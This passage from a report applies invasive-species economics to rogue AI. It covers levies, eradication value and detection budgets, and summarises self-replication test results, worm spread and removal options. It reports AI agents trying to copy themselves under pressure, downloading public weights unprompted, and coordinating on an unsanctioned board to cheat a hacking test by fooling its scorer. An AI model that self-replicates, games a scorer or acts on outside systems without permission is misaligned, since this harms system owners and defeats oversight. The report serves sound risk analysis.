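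A compulsory levy avoids the need for everyone to agree. In the study of Chilean needle grass, New Zealand could spend up to NZ$5.3 million a year to stop the slower spread, using a 3 per cent discount rate. That is NZ$1.34 per hectare if charged on all 3.96 million hectares of suitable pasture, but about NZ$1,700 if charged only on the 3,100 infested hectares. A flat levy is crude, however, because a farmer whose land the grass would reach in 150 years pays as much per hectare as one whose land it would reach next year. A levy on farmers also raises nothing from other people who benefit, such as those who value native grassland.

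Sharing the bill does not discourage people from bringing invaders in. To discourage them, Perrings proposes assurance bonds, under which importers put up money against the harm a new species might do. The bonds would also give importers a reason to investigate the species first. But the right amount is hard to set. Perrings cites a rule of thumb that one imported species in ten escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or one in 1,000 overall. If a pest does $1 billion of damage, the expected harm from each imported species is $1 million. A $1 million bond would cover only a thousandth of the damage from an actual pest, while a $1 billion bond would stop nearly all imports, including the 999 in every 1,000 species that would not become pests.

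Bonds also work only for species that an importer chose to bring in, not for accidental arrivals such as mussels on a hull or beetles in a pallet. A charge on each ship or container can raise money for inspection, but unlike the graded inspections of plant imports described earlier, a flat charge doesn't reward careful shippers.

None of these charges helps a country that cannot afford its own campaign. Perrings recommends an international body to strengthen control where it is weakest, and the second example shows the most a neighbour should be willing to contribute. Joint clearance saves North $6 million, so if South could raise only $9 million of its $15 million bill, North could pay the rest and be no worse off. If South raised less than $9 million, North would do better to live with the weed.

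## What is known about how rogue AI would spread and what removing it would cost?

The models above could apply to anything, living or not, that multiplies, does harm and costs money to remove. One example would be a population of rogue AIs, which are copies of an AI system that run without authorisation, obtain their own computing resources and make further copies. To use the models, a planner needs to know how often such populations would start, how fast they would grow, how large they could get, how much damage they would do, how soon anyone would find them, what removal would cost and how readily they would return. Researchers have begun to measure growth in tests, but they still rely on argument for most of the other inputs.

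The definition of an individual also matters. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) adapt population ecology to AI and count only active systems that can help add others. A copied file doesn't count until it runs, and a controller with its subagents counts as one.

No self-sustaining population of rogue AI is known to exist. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI agents have already broken out of the environments meant to hold them and broken into other people's systems. A self-sustaining population would require full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026.

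### Ordinary computer worms

The closest precedent with measured growth is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In July 2001 Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes and infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. In January 2003 Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached about 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Nobody could have organised a response to Slammer in that time. Only earlier spending on prevention, to install a patch that was already available, could have stopped it.

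In 2017, the worm WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later that year (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). A patch for the flaw both worms used had been available for months.

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it exploits stops it. An AI system would be harder to stop this way because it can look for a different weakness in each machine. But it would also be harder to copy and run. The Slammer worm fitted into one packet of about 400 bytes, while a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) usually takes tens of gigabytes and needs a powerful computer to run at a useful speed.

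### How often would one start?

A person could release a self-copying AI deliberately, or an AI system could escape on its own initiative. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, over half the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and came under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services an agent has deployed. Such tests create the pressure on purpose, so they cannot show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

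The nearest case outside a designed replication test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. They were trying to cheat on a hacking test and worked for days on ways to fool its scoring system. OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers for the test. The incident shows that agents can act together on outside systems without permission, but they did not establish a population that could sustain itself.

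METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and found that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments inside those companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to training that rewards agents for convincing people, in any way they can, that they have solved a problem.

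None of this gives a yearly rate of escapes. The lack of known escapes rules out only very high rates, and only if somebody would have noticed an escape. Openly available models first completed the whole replication sequence in published tests in May 2026, five months before Sourbut wrote. If escapes happened at random at a constant rate of seven a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in five months.

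### How fast would it grow?

The first systematic tests measured separate skills. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (its trained parameters) out of a secure system, installing them on new computers and persisting there. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the institute never tested the skills together in one continuous run.

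*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares RepliBench with another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, and calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. Its main objection is that neither study showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles. Tests of the whole replication sequence have since superseded both studies, but the objection still partly applies to the newer work.

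Air and colleagues told agents to break into a computer, install a working copy of a model there and start it. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model.

| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
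| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best systems could do by December 2026. However, the targets were easy because each had a single known type of weakness and no other defences.

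In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three computers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next. But longer chains are harder to complete. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on the first computer, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. If each copy tried only once, about one chain in a thousand would succeed on all three computers.

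Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation turns such scores into a growth rate:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

N is the number of copies, τ is the time an attempt takes, q is its chance of success, κ is the number of copies each success adds, and μ is the share of existing copies lost in that time. For Qwen3.6-27B, τ was about 54 minutes and q was 0.33. If each success adds one copy, the population grows as long as it loses less than a third of its copies every 54 minutes. With no losses, it would double in just under two hours.

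That is far too fast to use as a forecast, because the experimenters supplied each new target and nobody tried to stop the spread. Guan and colleagues ran a harder test, in which an AI-driven worm had to find its own way through an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. The worm ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, and used others it captured. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, through up to seven generations. This implies an average doubling time of about 1.6 days, probably shorter at the start, when more targets remained. Many of the infected machines could not run the model and relied on a captured GPU elsewhere, so there were fewer independent copies than infected machines.

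A rogue AI population would probably grow more slowly on cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a doubling time of days. In their simulated network, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

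The time available to respond differs greatly between these estimates. Growing from one copy to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings, which is 31 hours at the fastest rate above and seven weeks if the population doubles every three days. Even the slower rate is a g of about 84 a year in the earlier search model, compared with 5 for the fastest invader in the table.

### When copies have to pay their way

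Guan and colleagues' worm ran on hijacked computers, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra. A population of rogue AIs could also rent computing power with money it earns or steals. According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR's rogue replication threat model (2024) treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

If a rogue AI pays for its computing power, its growth depends on its profit. In an invented example, a copy rents a server for $50 a day, and starting another copy costs $500.

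| Income per copy per day | Surplus | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | −$5 | Copies shut down when savings run out |
| $50 | 0 | None |
| $60 | $10 | Doubles every 35 days |
| $100 | $50 | Doubles every 7 days |

A fall in income from $60 to $50 would stop growth. Defenders could therefore stop this kind of population from growing without finding every copy, by blocking payments or making its frauds less profitable. Income per copy might also fall as more copies compete for the same victims. A population on stolen machines has no rent to pay, so financial pressure would affect it much less. None of the replication tests by Air, Guan or Zhou and their colleagues measured how much an agent could earn.

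### Could a small population die out?

Crawley and Tanaka's equation has no minimum viable population if copies work alone, because gains and losses both rise in proportion to the number of copies, N. If copies collaborate, a larger group may find weaknesses that a smaller one would miss. The chance of success then rises with N, which can create an Allee threshold (a size below which the population shrinks) like those of sparse animal populations.

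Crawley and Tanaka treat an attack as a search through branching possibilities, where each extra level of depth solves a fixed share of the remaining cases but multiplies the work. If useful work rises as a power of group size, the chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)N<sup>−s</sup>,

where p₁ is the chance for a single copy and s measures how much collaboration helps. Suppose p₁ is 6 per cent, a success doubles the group, and the group loses 20 per cent of its members during each attempt. The threshold is 5 copies if s is 0.1, 25 if s is 0.05 and about 3,200 if s is 0.02. A small error in s could therefore change the advice from removing almost every copy to letting several thousand die out.

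Nobody has measured s for this task, and Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework, not a forecast. They propose estimating the threshold by testing gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments, and warn that the threshold may fall with each new generation of AI models. A few surviving copies would then be riskier than a few surviving stoats, because copies that were too few to recover could switch to a better model and start multiplying again.

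### How large could it get?

The available hardware limits how many copies of a rogue AI can run at once (its carrying capacity), and that limit depends heavily on the model's size. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 2.5 terabytes, and holding it in working memory would take about four servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. Few places have that equipment, and their operators have good reason to watch it. Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, ran on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

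Zhou and Freeman used even smaller hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. At that ratio, a million captured boxes would support about 67,000 copies, so a count of vulnerable devices would greatly overstate the number of copies.

Nobody knows how many suitable machines a rogue AI could take over. In Guan and colleagues' network, the worm reached only 62 per cent of the machines in a week, even though every machine had a weakness. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computing power never runs short, so their equation can't predict where growth would stop.

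### How much damage would it do?

The damage from earlier worms depended mainly on what they did to the machines they reached. WannaCry and NotPetya were destructive, but a worm that only copied itself could spread as widely and do much less damage. The same would be true of rogue AI. A large population that did little beyond running itself might use some of its victims' electricity and computing time, while a few copies inside a widely used software supplier could do far more harm.

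This fits poorly with models in which damage rises in proportion to population, and it makes past worms a weak guide to total damage. NotPetya did $10 billion in damage, so self-spreading software can do harm on that scale, but we can't infer from it what an AI population would choose to do or how well it would do it.

Forecasts vary widely. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes security specialists on both sides. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the entire internet nearly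 impossible because its networks and technologies are varied. None of these forecasts estimates the damage per copy, which the invasion models require.

### How soon would anyone find it?

The replication tests cannot answer this because they did not test concealment. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no tools for hiding traces of its activity, and Air and colleagues used targets that had no defenders.

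Detection would probably depend on where the copies ran. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its use and cut off suspicious accounts, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model on a stolen computer that way. The owner of an expensive GPU server may notice that someone else is using it, while the owner of a TV box probably won't. Criminals already run cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines, which Crawley and Tanaka cite as a precedent for AI systems doing the same.

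Defenders might have an advantage over weed crews because copies of a program can share files or patterns of network traffic, so capturing one copy may help them find the rest. An AI system that devises a new attack for each machine would leave fewer common traces, but machines hosting the same model would still have to store and run it.

Finding the copies would not necessarily reveal who was behind them. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response, so planners should allow time to investigate after detection.

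### What would removal involve?

Defenders would have to shut down about 21 per cent of copies every day to stop a population that doubles every three days from growing. A cloud provider might be able to shut down a copy on its servers quickly once it had identified it. Copies on household devices would be spread among owners in many countries, few of whom would know about them. If some providers or countries left copies running, those copies could reinfect everyone else, which is the weakest-link problem again. No published estimate gives the cost of removing a copy or how steeply that cost would rise for the last few.

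Most published work on removal concerns emergencies much larger than a few infected servers. Vermeer, in a paper for RAND, examines three ways of countering a rogue AI that has spread around the world:

- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, set off by a nuclear explosion, would destroy electronics across a wide area, including equipment that had nothing to do with the AI.
- A global internet shutdown would interrupt the AI's communications and spread, along with everything else that depends on the network. It would not erase copies already on machines, so it is closer to containment than eradication.
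- A specialised "tool AI" would hunt the rogue system. It might do less direct harm, but its makers would have to release another powerful program into the same networks.

All three options might not work and could do serious collateral damage. Vermeer chose options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of clearing a small population early. They resemble the poisoning of Darwin's marinas, which killed everything else in the water along with the invader, but they would act on a vastly larger scale.

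Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". For the second group, he recommends investing in resilience by limiting what an AI system could attack. This resembles asset-based protection, except that the work would have to begin before the incident.

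### Could it come back?

Removal would not last if someone could start the population again. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger security for model weights. This could keep a company's private models from escaping, but it does nothing about weights that anyone can already download. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, agents downloaded a fresh copy of the model from a public website instead of transferring it from the machine they were on, although no one had suggested it.

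Published weights are therefore rather like a seed bank that crews can never clear. They can be harmless for years and still supply a new population later. The published models are also improving. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in the table above.

Patching would make some machines permanently harder to reinvade, whereas clearing a field gives no such protection. But Guan and colleagues' worm used security advisories to exploit three weaknesses that became public after its model was trained. Protection would last only if owners kept patching faster than such a system could exploit newly announced weaknesses.

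### The inputs and the disagreement

| Input | Best evidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | No full escape known by October 2026; some models try to copy themselves in tests | Yearly rate of escapes and deliberate releases |
| Growth rate | 20 of 33 machines in a week; forecast doubling time of days on household devices | Speed against active defenders |
| Carrying capacity | A 27-billion-parameter model runs on one GPU, and a 26-billion one on 15 TV boxes | Number of machines it could capture and keep |
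| Damage | More than $10 billion from a conventional worm | Damage per copy, and whether it rises with numbers |
| Detection rate | No measurement | Time to find the first copy and the last |
| Removal cost | No measurement; qualitative studies of extreme measures | Cost per copy, especially when few remain |
| Reinvasion | Agents downloaded public weights in tests | How often new populations would start after removal |

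People who expect rogue AI to spread quickly in a way that is hard to reverse put most weight on the rising test scores and the lack of a central off switch. Sceptics doubt that the tests resemble real conditions. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's researchers launched the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. This is a strong objection to treating the eight-machine result as a forecast. It is weaker against Guan and colleagues' test, where the worm had to find and exploit weaknesses itself, although the experimenters had put them there.

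The other main objection is that rogue AI would need substantial resources. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that an AI swarm needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked devices) costs little to keep running. He calls this "a clear leash". Guan and colleagues' worm eased this constraint by running on the machines it captured, but it still needed GPUs. A rogue population might hold only a tiny share of the world's supply, and that share could shrink if sellers became more careful. The population would also fall behind the leading laboratories unless it could improve itself or obtain newer models.

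But cutting off that supply would not be simple. Blocking rentals might mean checking everyone who wants a server with eight GPUs, and it would not affect stolen machines. Removal could also be difficult even if the sceptics are right about the damage. A population too weak to threaten governments or take over the internet could survive for years on neglected devices, just as an invasive plant can be impossible to eradicate even if it never covers the whole country.

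## How would the models price early spending against rogue AI?

Many of the inputs are unmeasured, but the invasion models can still show which unknowns matter most and which conclusions hold across a wide range of guesses. The worked examples below use invented prices.

### Removing a copy now or next week

Olson and Roy's test compares the cost of removing one unit of an invader today with the cost of removing its descendants later. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to remove and the population doubles every week. Removing the two copies that exist next week will cost $2,000, which has a present value of $1,998 at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. At that discount rate, even if the copies do no damage, removing them now is cheaper than removing them later if the population doubles more than about once every 14 years.

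As with weeds, the result holds only where removal is possible and worthwhile, and where the population still has room to grow. It also assumes that the cost of removing each copy stays the same, which is doubtful for software. Suppose removing a copy costs $10,000 until analysts find a reliable way to recognise the program, and $100 after that. If the number of copies doubles every 7 days and the analysts need three weeks, each original copy becomes eight, which together cost $800 to remove. Waiting is then much cheaper than starting at once, unless the copies do serious damage in the meantime. At that growth rate, a hundredfold fall in unit cost offsets about 47 days of growth.

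Having the $100 method ready before the outbreak is the cheapest outcome in this example. Removing 1,000 copies immediately costs $10 million with the old method and $100,000 with the new one, while waiting for the new method costs $800,000. Some of the best early spending may therefore go toward developing removal tools before an outbreak.

### What a month's delay costs

The cost of delay depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The table starts with 100 copies, which would cost $100,000 to remove at once. Each copy does $100 of damage a day.

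| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Removal cost after 30 days | Damage during the 30 days | Rise in removal cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,024 times | $102m | $44m | 26% |
| 7 days | 19.5 times | $1.95m | $1.9m | 10% |
| 30 days | 2 times | $200,000 | $430,000 | 2.3% |
| 180 days | 1.12 times | $112,000 | $320,000 | 0.4% |

An AI population with a 7-day doubling time would multiply as much in a month as the weed in the first section, which grows at a rate of 0.5 a year while rare, does in about six years. Taking a year to approve a weed programme does some harm, but the same procedure would be useless against that AI population. If the AI population instead doubled every 180 days, it would grow little during a month spent on getting the response right.

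A planner who does not know the doubling time would underestimate expected growth by using an average doubling time. If 7, 30 and 180 days are equally likely, the average is 72 days, at which the population would multiply by 1.33 in a month. But the average growth across the three cases is a factor of 7.5, because the population grows far more in the 7-day case than in the other two. Uncertainty about speed is therefore a reason to act sooner, at least while the population is far from its limit.

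### How soon defenders would have to find it

In the earlier search model, a population's average size at detection stays finite only if the detection rate exceeds the growth rate. This means the average time to detection must be less than 1.44 doubling times, or about 10 days for a population that doubles every 7 days and 43 days for one that doubles every 30. Equivalently, searchers must find more than half of all populations before they double.

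Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That would be fast enough for a 30-day doubling time but not for a 7-day one. The figure comes from ordinary intrusions, so it is only a rough guide to how long a rogue AI would stay hidden. The Office of Rep. Lieu says in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days before and during the Hugging Face hack. One incident can't establish an average, and those agents did not form a self-sustaining population.

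Missing the threshold still leaves the cost finite in practice, because hardware eventually runs out. The next table is based on an assumed median detection time of 10 days and enough hardware for at most 100,000 copies.

| Doubling time | Average number of copies when found | Chance of filling all the room first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4,500 | 1 in 32 |
| 7 days | 103 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 30 days | 1.5 | Negligible |

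With a 7-day doubling time, half of all populations have fewer than three copies when someone finds them. The average is 103 copies because a few populations go unnoticed for months. Years of small, cheap incidents would therefore be poor evidence that defenders were searching enough.

The earlier formula also gives the search budget that minimizes total cost. With the arrival rate and costs from the original example, and room for 100,000 copies, that budget is about $2 million a year for a 180-day doubling time, $9 million for 30 days and $32 million for 7 days. At the 7-day doubling time, the budget is slightly too small to keep pace with growth, because the extra few million dollars needed would exceed the savings.

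### When the population keeps coming back

So far each population has been a separate event, but a new one could start soon after defenders remove the last. Suppose eradication saves B a year until the next release, and releases happen at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that none has happened after t years is exp(−λt). If ρ is the discount rate, compounded continuously, the present value of one eradication is

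∫ B exp(−ρt) exp(−λt) dt = B/(ρ + λ).

Without reinvasion it would be B/ρ. The rate of reinvasion therefore works like an addition to the discount rate. With B at $100 million a year and ρ at 5 per cent, the values are:

| New releases | Value of one eradication |
|---|---|
| Never | $2bn |
| Once in 100 years | $1.67bn |
| Once in 10 years | $667m |
| Once a year | $95m |
| Ten a year | $10m |

With one release a year, eradication is worth about a twenty-first of what permanent eradication would be worth. The formula understates this value because it ignores the time a new population needs to grow. A population that doubles every week takes about four months to grow from one copy to 100,000, and including that delay raises the value from $95 million to about $125 million.

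Eradication can still be worth repeating. If each campaign costs $30 million, it pays as long as there are fewer than about 3.3 releases a year. If earlier detection cuts the cost to $5 million, the limit rises to about 20. Prevention and standing detection are worth favouring because their benefits carry over from one release to the next. With one release a year and $30 million campaigns, halving the rate of release saves $15 million a year, or $300 million in present value. Cutting the cost of each campaign to $5 million saves $500 million in present value. Both figures exclude the cost of the measures.

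Openly released model weights probably raise λ in a way that is hard to reverse, because anyone who has downloaded a model can start a new population with it. If a million people held suitable weights and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a self-copying system, deliberately or by accident, there would be one release a year on average. The cost would deter few of them, since Air and colleagues put the price of renting a machine that can run the smaller models they tested at $1–2 an hour. They add that safety training does not solve the problem, because a user can remove it by training the model further.

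How much a precaution helps depends on where the releases come from. Suppose private models cause 0.2 releases a year and open ones cause 1. Perfect security at every AI company would raise the value of an eradication only from $80 million to $95 million. Preventing all releases from open models instead would raise it to $400 million. These rates are invented, and private models could actually cause more releases than open ones, since the strongest private models are more capable than anything published.

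λ should count only releases that establish a population, so patching vulnerable machines lowers it even when the weights remain available. An old model may also lose its ability to spread as owners fix the weaknesses it can exploit. The rate then depends on how the newest open models compare with current defences, and the last chance to stop a particular model from adding to it is before someone publishes it.

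### Prevention and the worst case

Leung and colleagues' rule for zebra mussels values prevention as the fall in the probability of invasion multiplied by the loss. Invasion economics suggests that this product could be large for rogue AI. Epanchin-Niell and Liebhold (2015), in *Benefits of invasion prevention*, found that keeping out a forest pest is worth more if the pest would spread faster or earlier. *The benefits of preventing invasive species*, a summary of the same research in Resources, adds that prevention is also worth more if damage would soon follow arrival. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, damage of $1 billion a year for ever has a present value of about $20 billion if it starts now, but only $7.5 billion if it starts in 20 years. If an AI population grew within months, the damage it caused would be discounted very little.

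The size of the loss is much less certain than its timing. The table gives the value of lowering the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point.

| Worst case | Loss | Value of a one-point reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Damage like NotPetya's | $10bn | $100m |
| Damage on the scale Amodei warned of | $300bn | $3bn |
| Death of everyone in the United States, at $10m a life | $3,400tn | $34tn |

The last row is 340,000 times the first, so even a remote chance of it can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a rogue population would usually do $10 billion of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the country. The expected loss would be $350 billion, 97 per cent of it from the remote chance. No replication test can distinguish that chance from one in a million, but at one in a million the expected loss would be $13 billion, about three-quarters of it from ordinary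 damage.

Insurers face a milder version of this problem when they price rare disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would at least make the assumptions explicit, though insurers would have no past cases of self-sustaining rogue AI to start from, as they do with terrorist attacks.

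Expert surveys are another way to estimate the fall in probability. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI misalignment 8 percentage points lower, at 9 per cent, if governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The study warns that the drop could reflect both how severe the experts initially thought the risk was and how treatable they thought it was. The estimate also covers misalignment in general, so only part of the 8 points would come from stopping rogue populations.

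### How much to spend on AI risk as a whole

The most direct economic estimate comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, who considers the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. His model has a single decision. People choose how much of their income to give up each year for T years, and at the end the catastrophe either happens or does not. If they spend x, its probability is

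δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. People should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of extra safety. At that point,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life,

where s is the share of GDP spent, effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the product is 1.8 per cent, so even weak measures would justify spending nearly 2 per cent of GDP.

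In the baseline of his full model, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years, half of it avoidable. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
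|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective measures can raise or lower the best budget. Increasing effectiveness from 20 to 50 per cent makes spending more worthwhile, but at 80 per cent a smaller budget removes most of the avoidable risk.

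Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. With the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent, optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When he let the risk reach 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 per cent. The average therefore depends heavily on the range he chose, but under both ranges spending should probably exceed 1 per cent.

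For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim this was the right amount. Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school and reports his view that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, far above what it spends now.

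Much of the case for early spending rests on the value of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly use standard cost-benefit analysis in *Longtermism's Limited Role* to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no special weight to the distant future. A case built on future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments could not adopt as policy.

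The zeros in Jones's simulations matter for rogue AI in particular. Spending is worthwhile in his model only if, approximately,

ξ × T × W > 1.

ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so the product is 3. But the 1 per cent risk covers every way AI might kill everyone, including its use by people to design a virus. If rogue populations accounted for a tenth of it, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget against them would be zero.

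That isn't enough reason to spend nothing, because ξ would probably change as well. Measures against one narrow danger may cost far less than measures against all of them. If spending a year's GDP could remove 99 per cent of the avoidable part of this smaller risk, the first dollar would again return almost $3. A weed programme can estimate such a number from past campaigns, but Jones had to assume it. His result therefore supports a large overall budget better than it supports any particular item in it.

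*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like this assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining whether it would have an incentive to. If such a system gained more from people than from attacking them, δ₀ would be lower. This objection affects the last row of the worst-case table more than the first, because a population that steals computing power does some harm even without wanting to hurt anyone.

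### Spending early or late

Jones's model gives a yearly amount to spend but not a schedule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the timing for loss of control over AI in general, during an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, a company gives 50 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers.

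Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces every later danger, so the same knowledge is worth more if it comes earlier. Removing a weed before it spreads has a similar advantage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) links models of this kind to earlier ones from environmental economics, in which the chance of an environmental catastrophe depends on a stock that a planner controls.

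In Gan's main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise receive during the period, and the extra safety work is concentrated early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with. In both cases the extra work removes about half of the accumulated hazard (the H in a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H)), so the two results are the same finding applied to different starting risks. Gan presents them as conditional on risk judgements, not as forecasts.

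Earlier growth models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner imply the reverse, that the share going to safety should rise as society gets richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions in his model: lost services count the same at every date, the danger ends when the period does, and learning depends on safety's share of computing power, not on the amount. The second assumption is doubtful for rogue AI. If published weights can start a new population in any year, the danger continues after the 18 months, and some of the money should go to lasting defences.

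Competition also affects whether anyone spends early. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can race ahead or pause while safety work catches up. A higher hazard, faster safety progress and a lower discount rate each make pausing more likely in equilibrium. The discount rate, which hardly affected when to remove a copy, matters here because pausing gives up gains now for safety later. Jones told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the race to continue without it and so keeps racing. The two regions in the earlier example face a similar problem, since each does worst by clearing the weed alone.

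### A network has no edge

The arithmetic above treats rogue AI as an invader that spreads at a fixed rate and does not react. Real populations would differ from weeds in several ways. One is that a large weed infestation is relatively cheap to contain because its edge grows more slowly than its area, whereas on a network where any machine can contact any other, every infected machine is on the edge. A hundred times as many copies would have a hundred times as much edge, and there would be no front along which to set up a barrier zone.

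An epidemic is a closer model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue behaviour that spreads between AI agents through the text they exchange, without any copying of weights. An agent's session can turn rogue on its own or after it receives such text. How far the behaviour spreads depends on which models are connected, how many others each agent passes work to, and how quickly a rogue session recovers or someone contains it. The study measured only single sessions and single handoffs, so experiments on connected groups are still needed to measure the contact and recovery rates that would show whether an outbreak grows.

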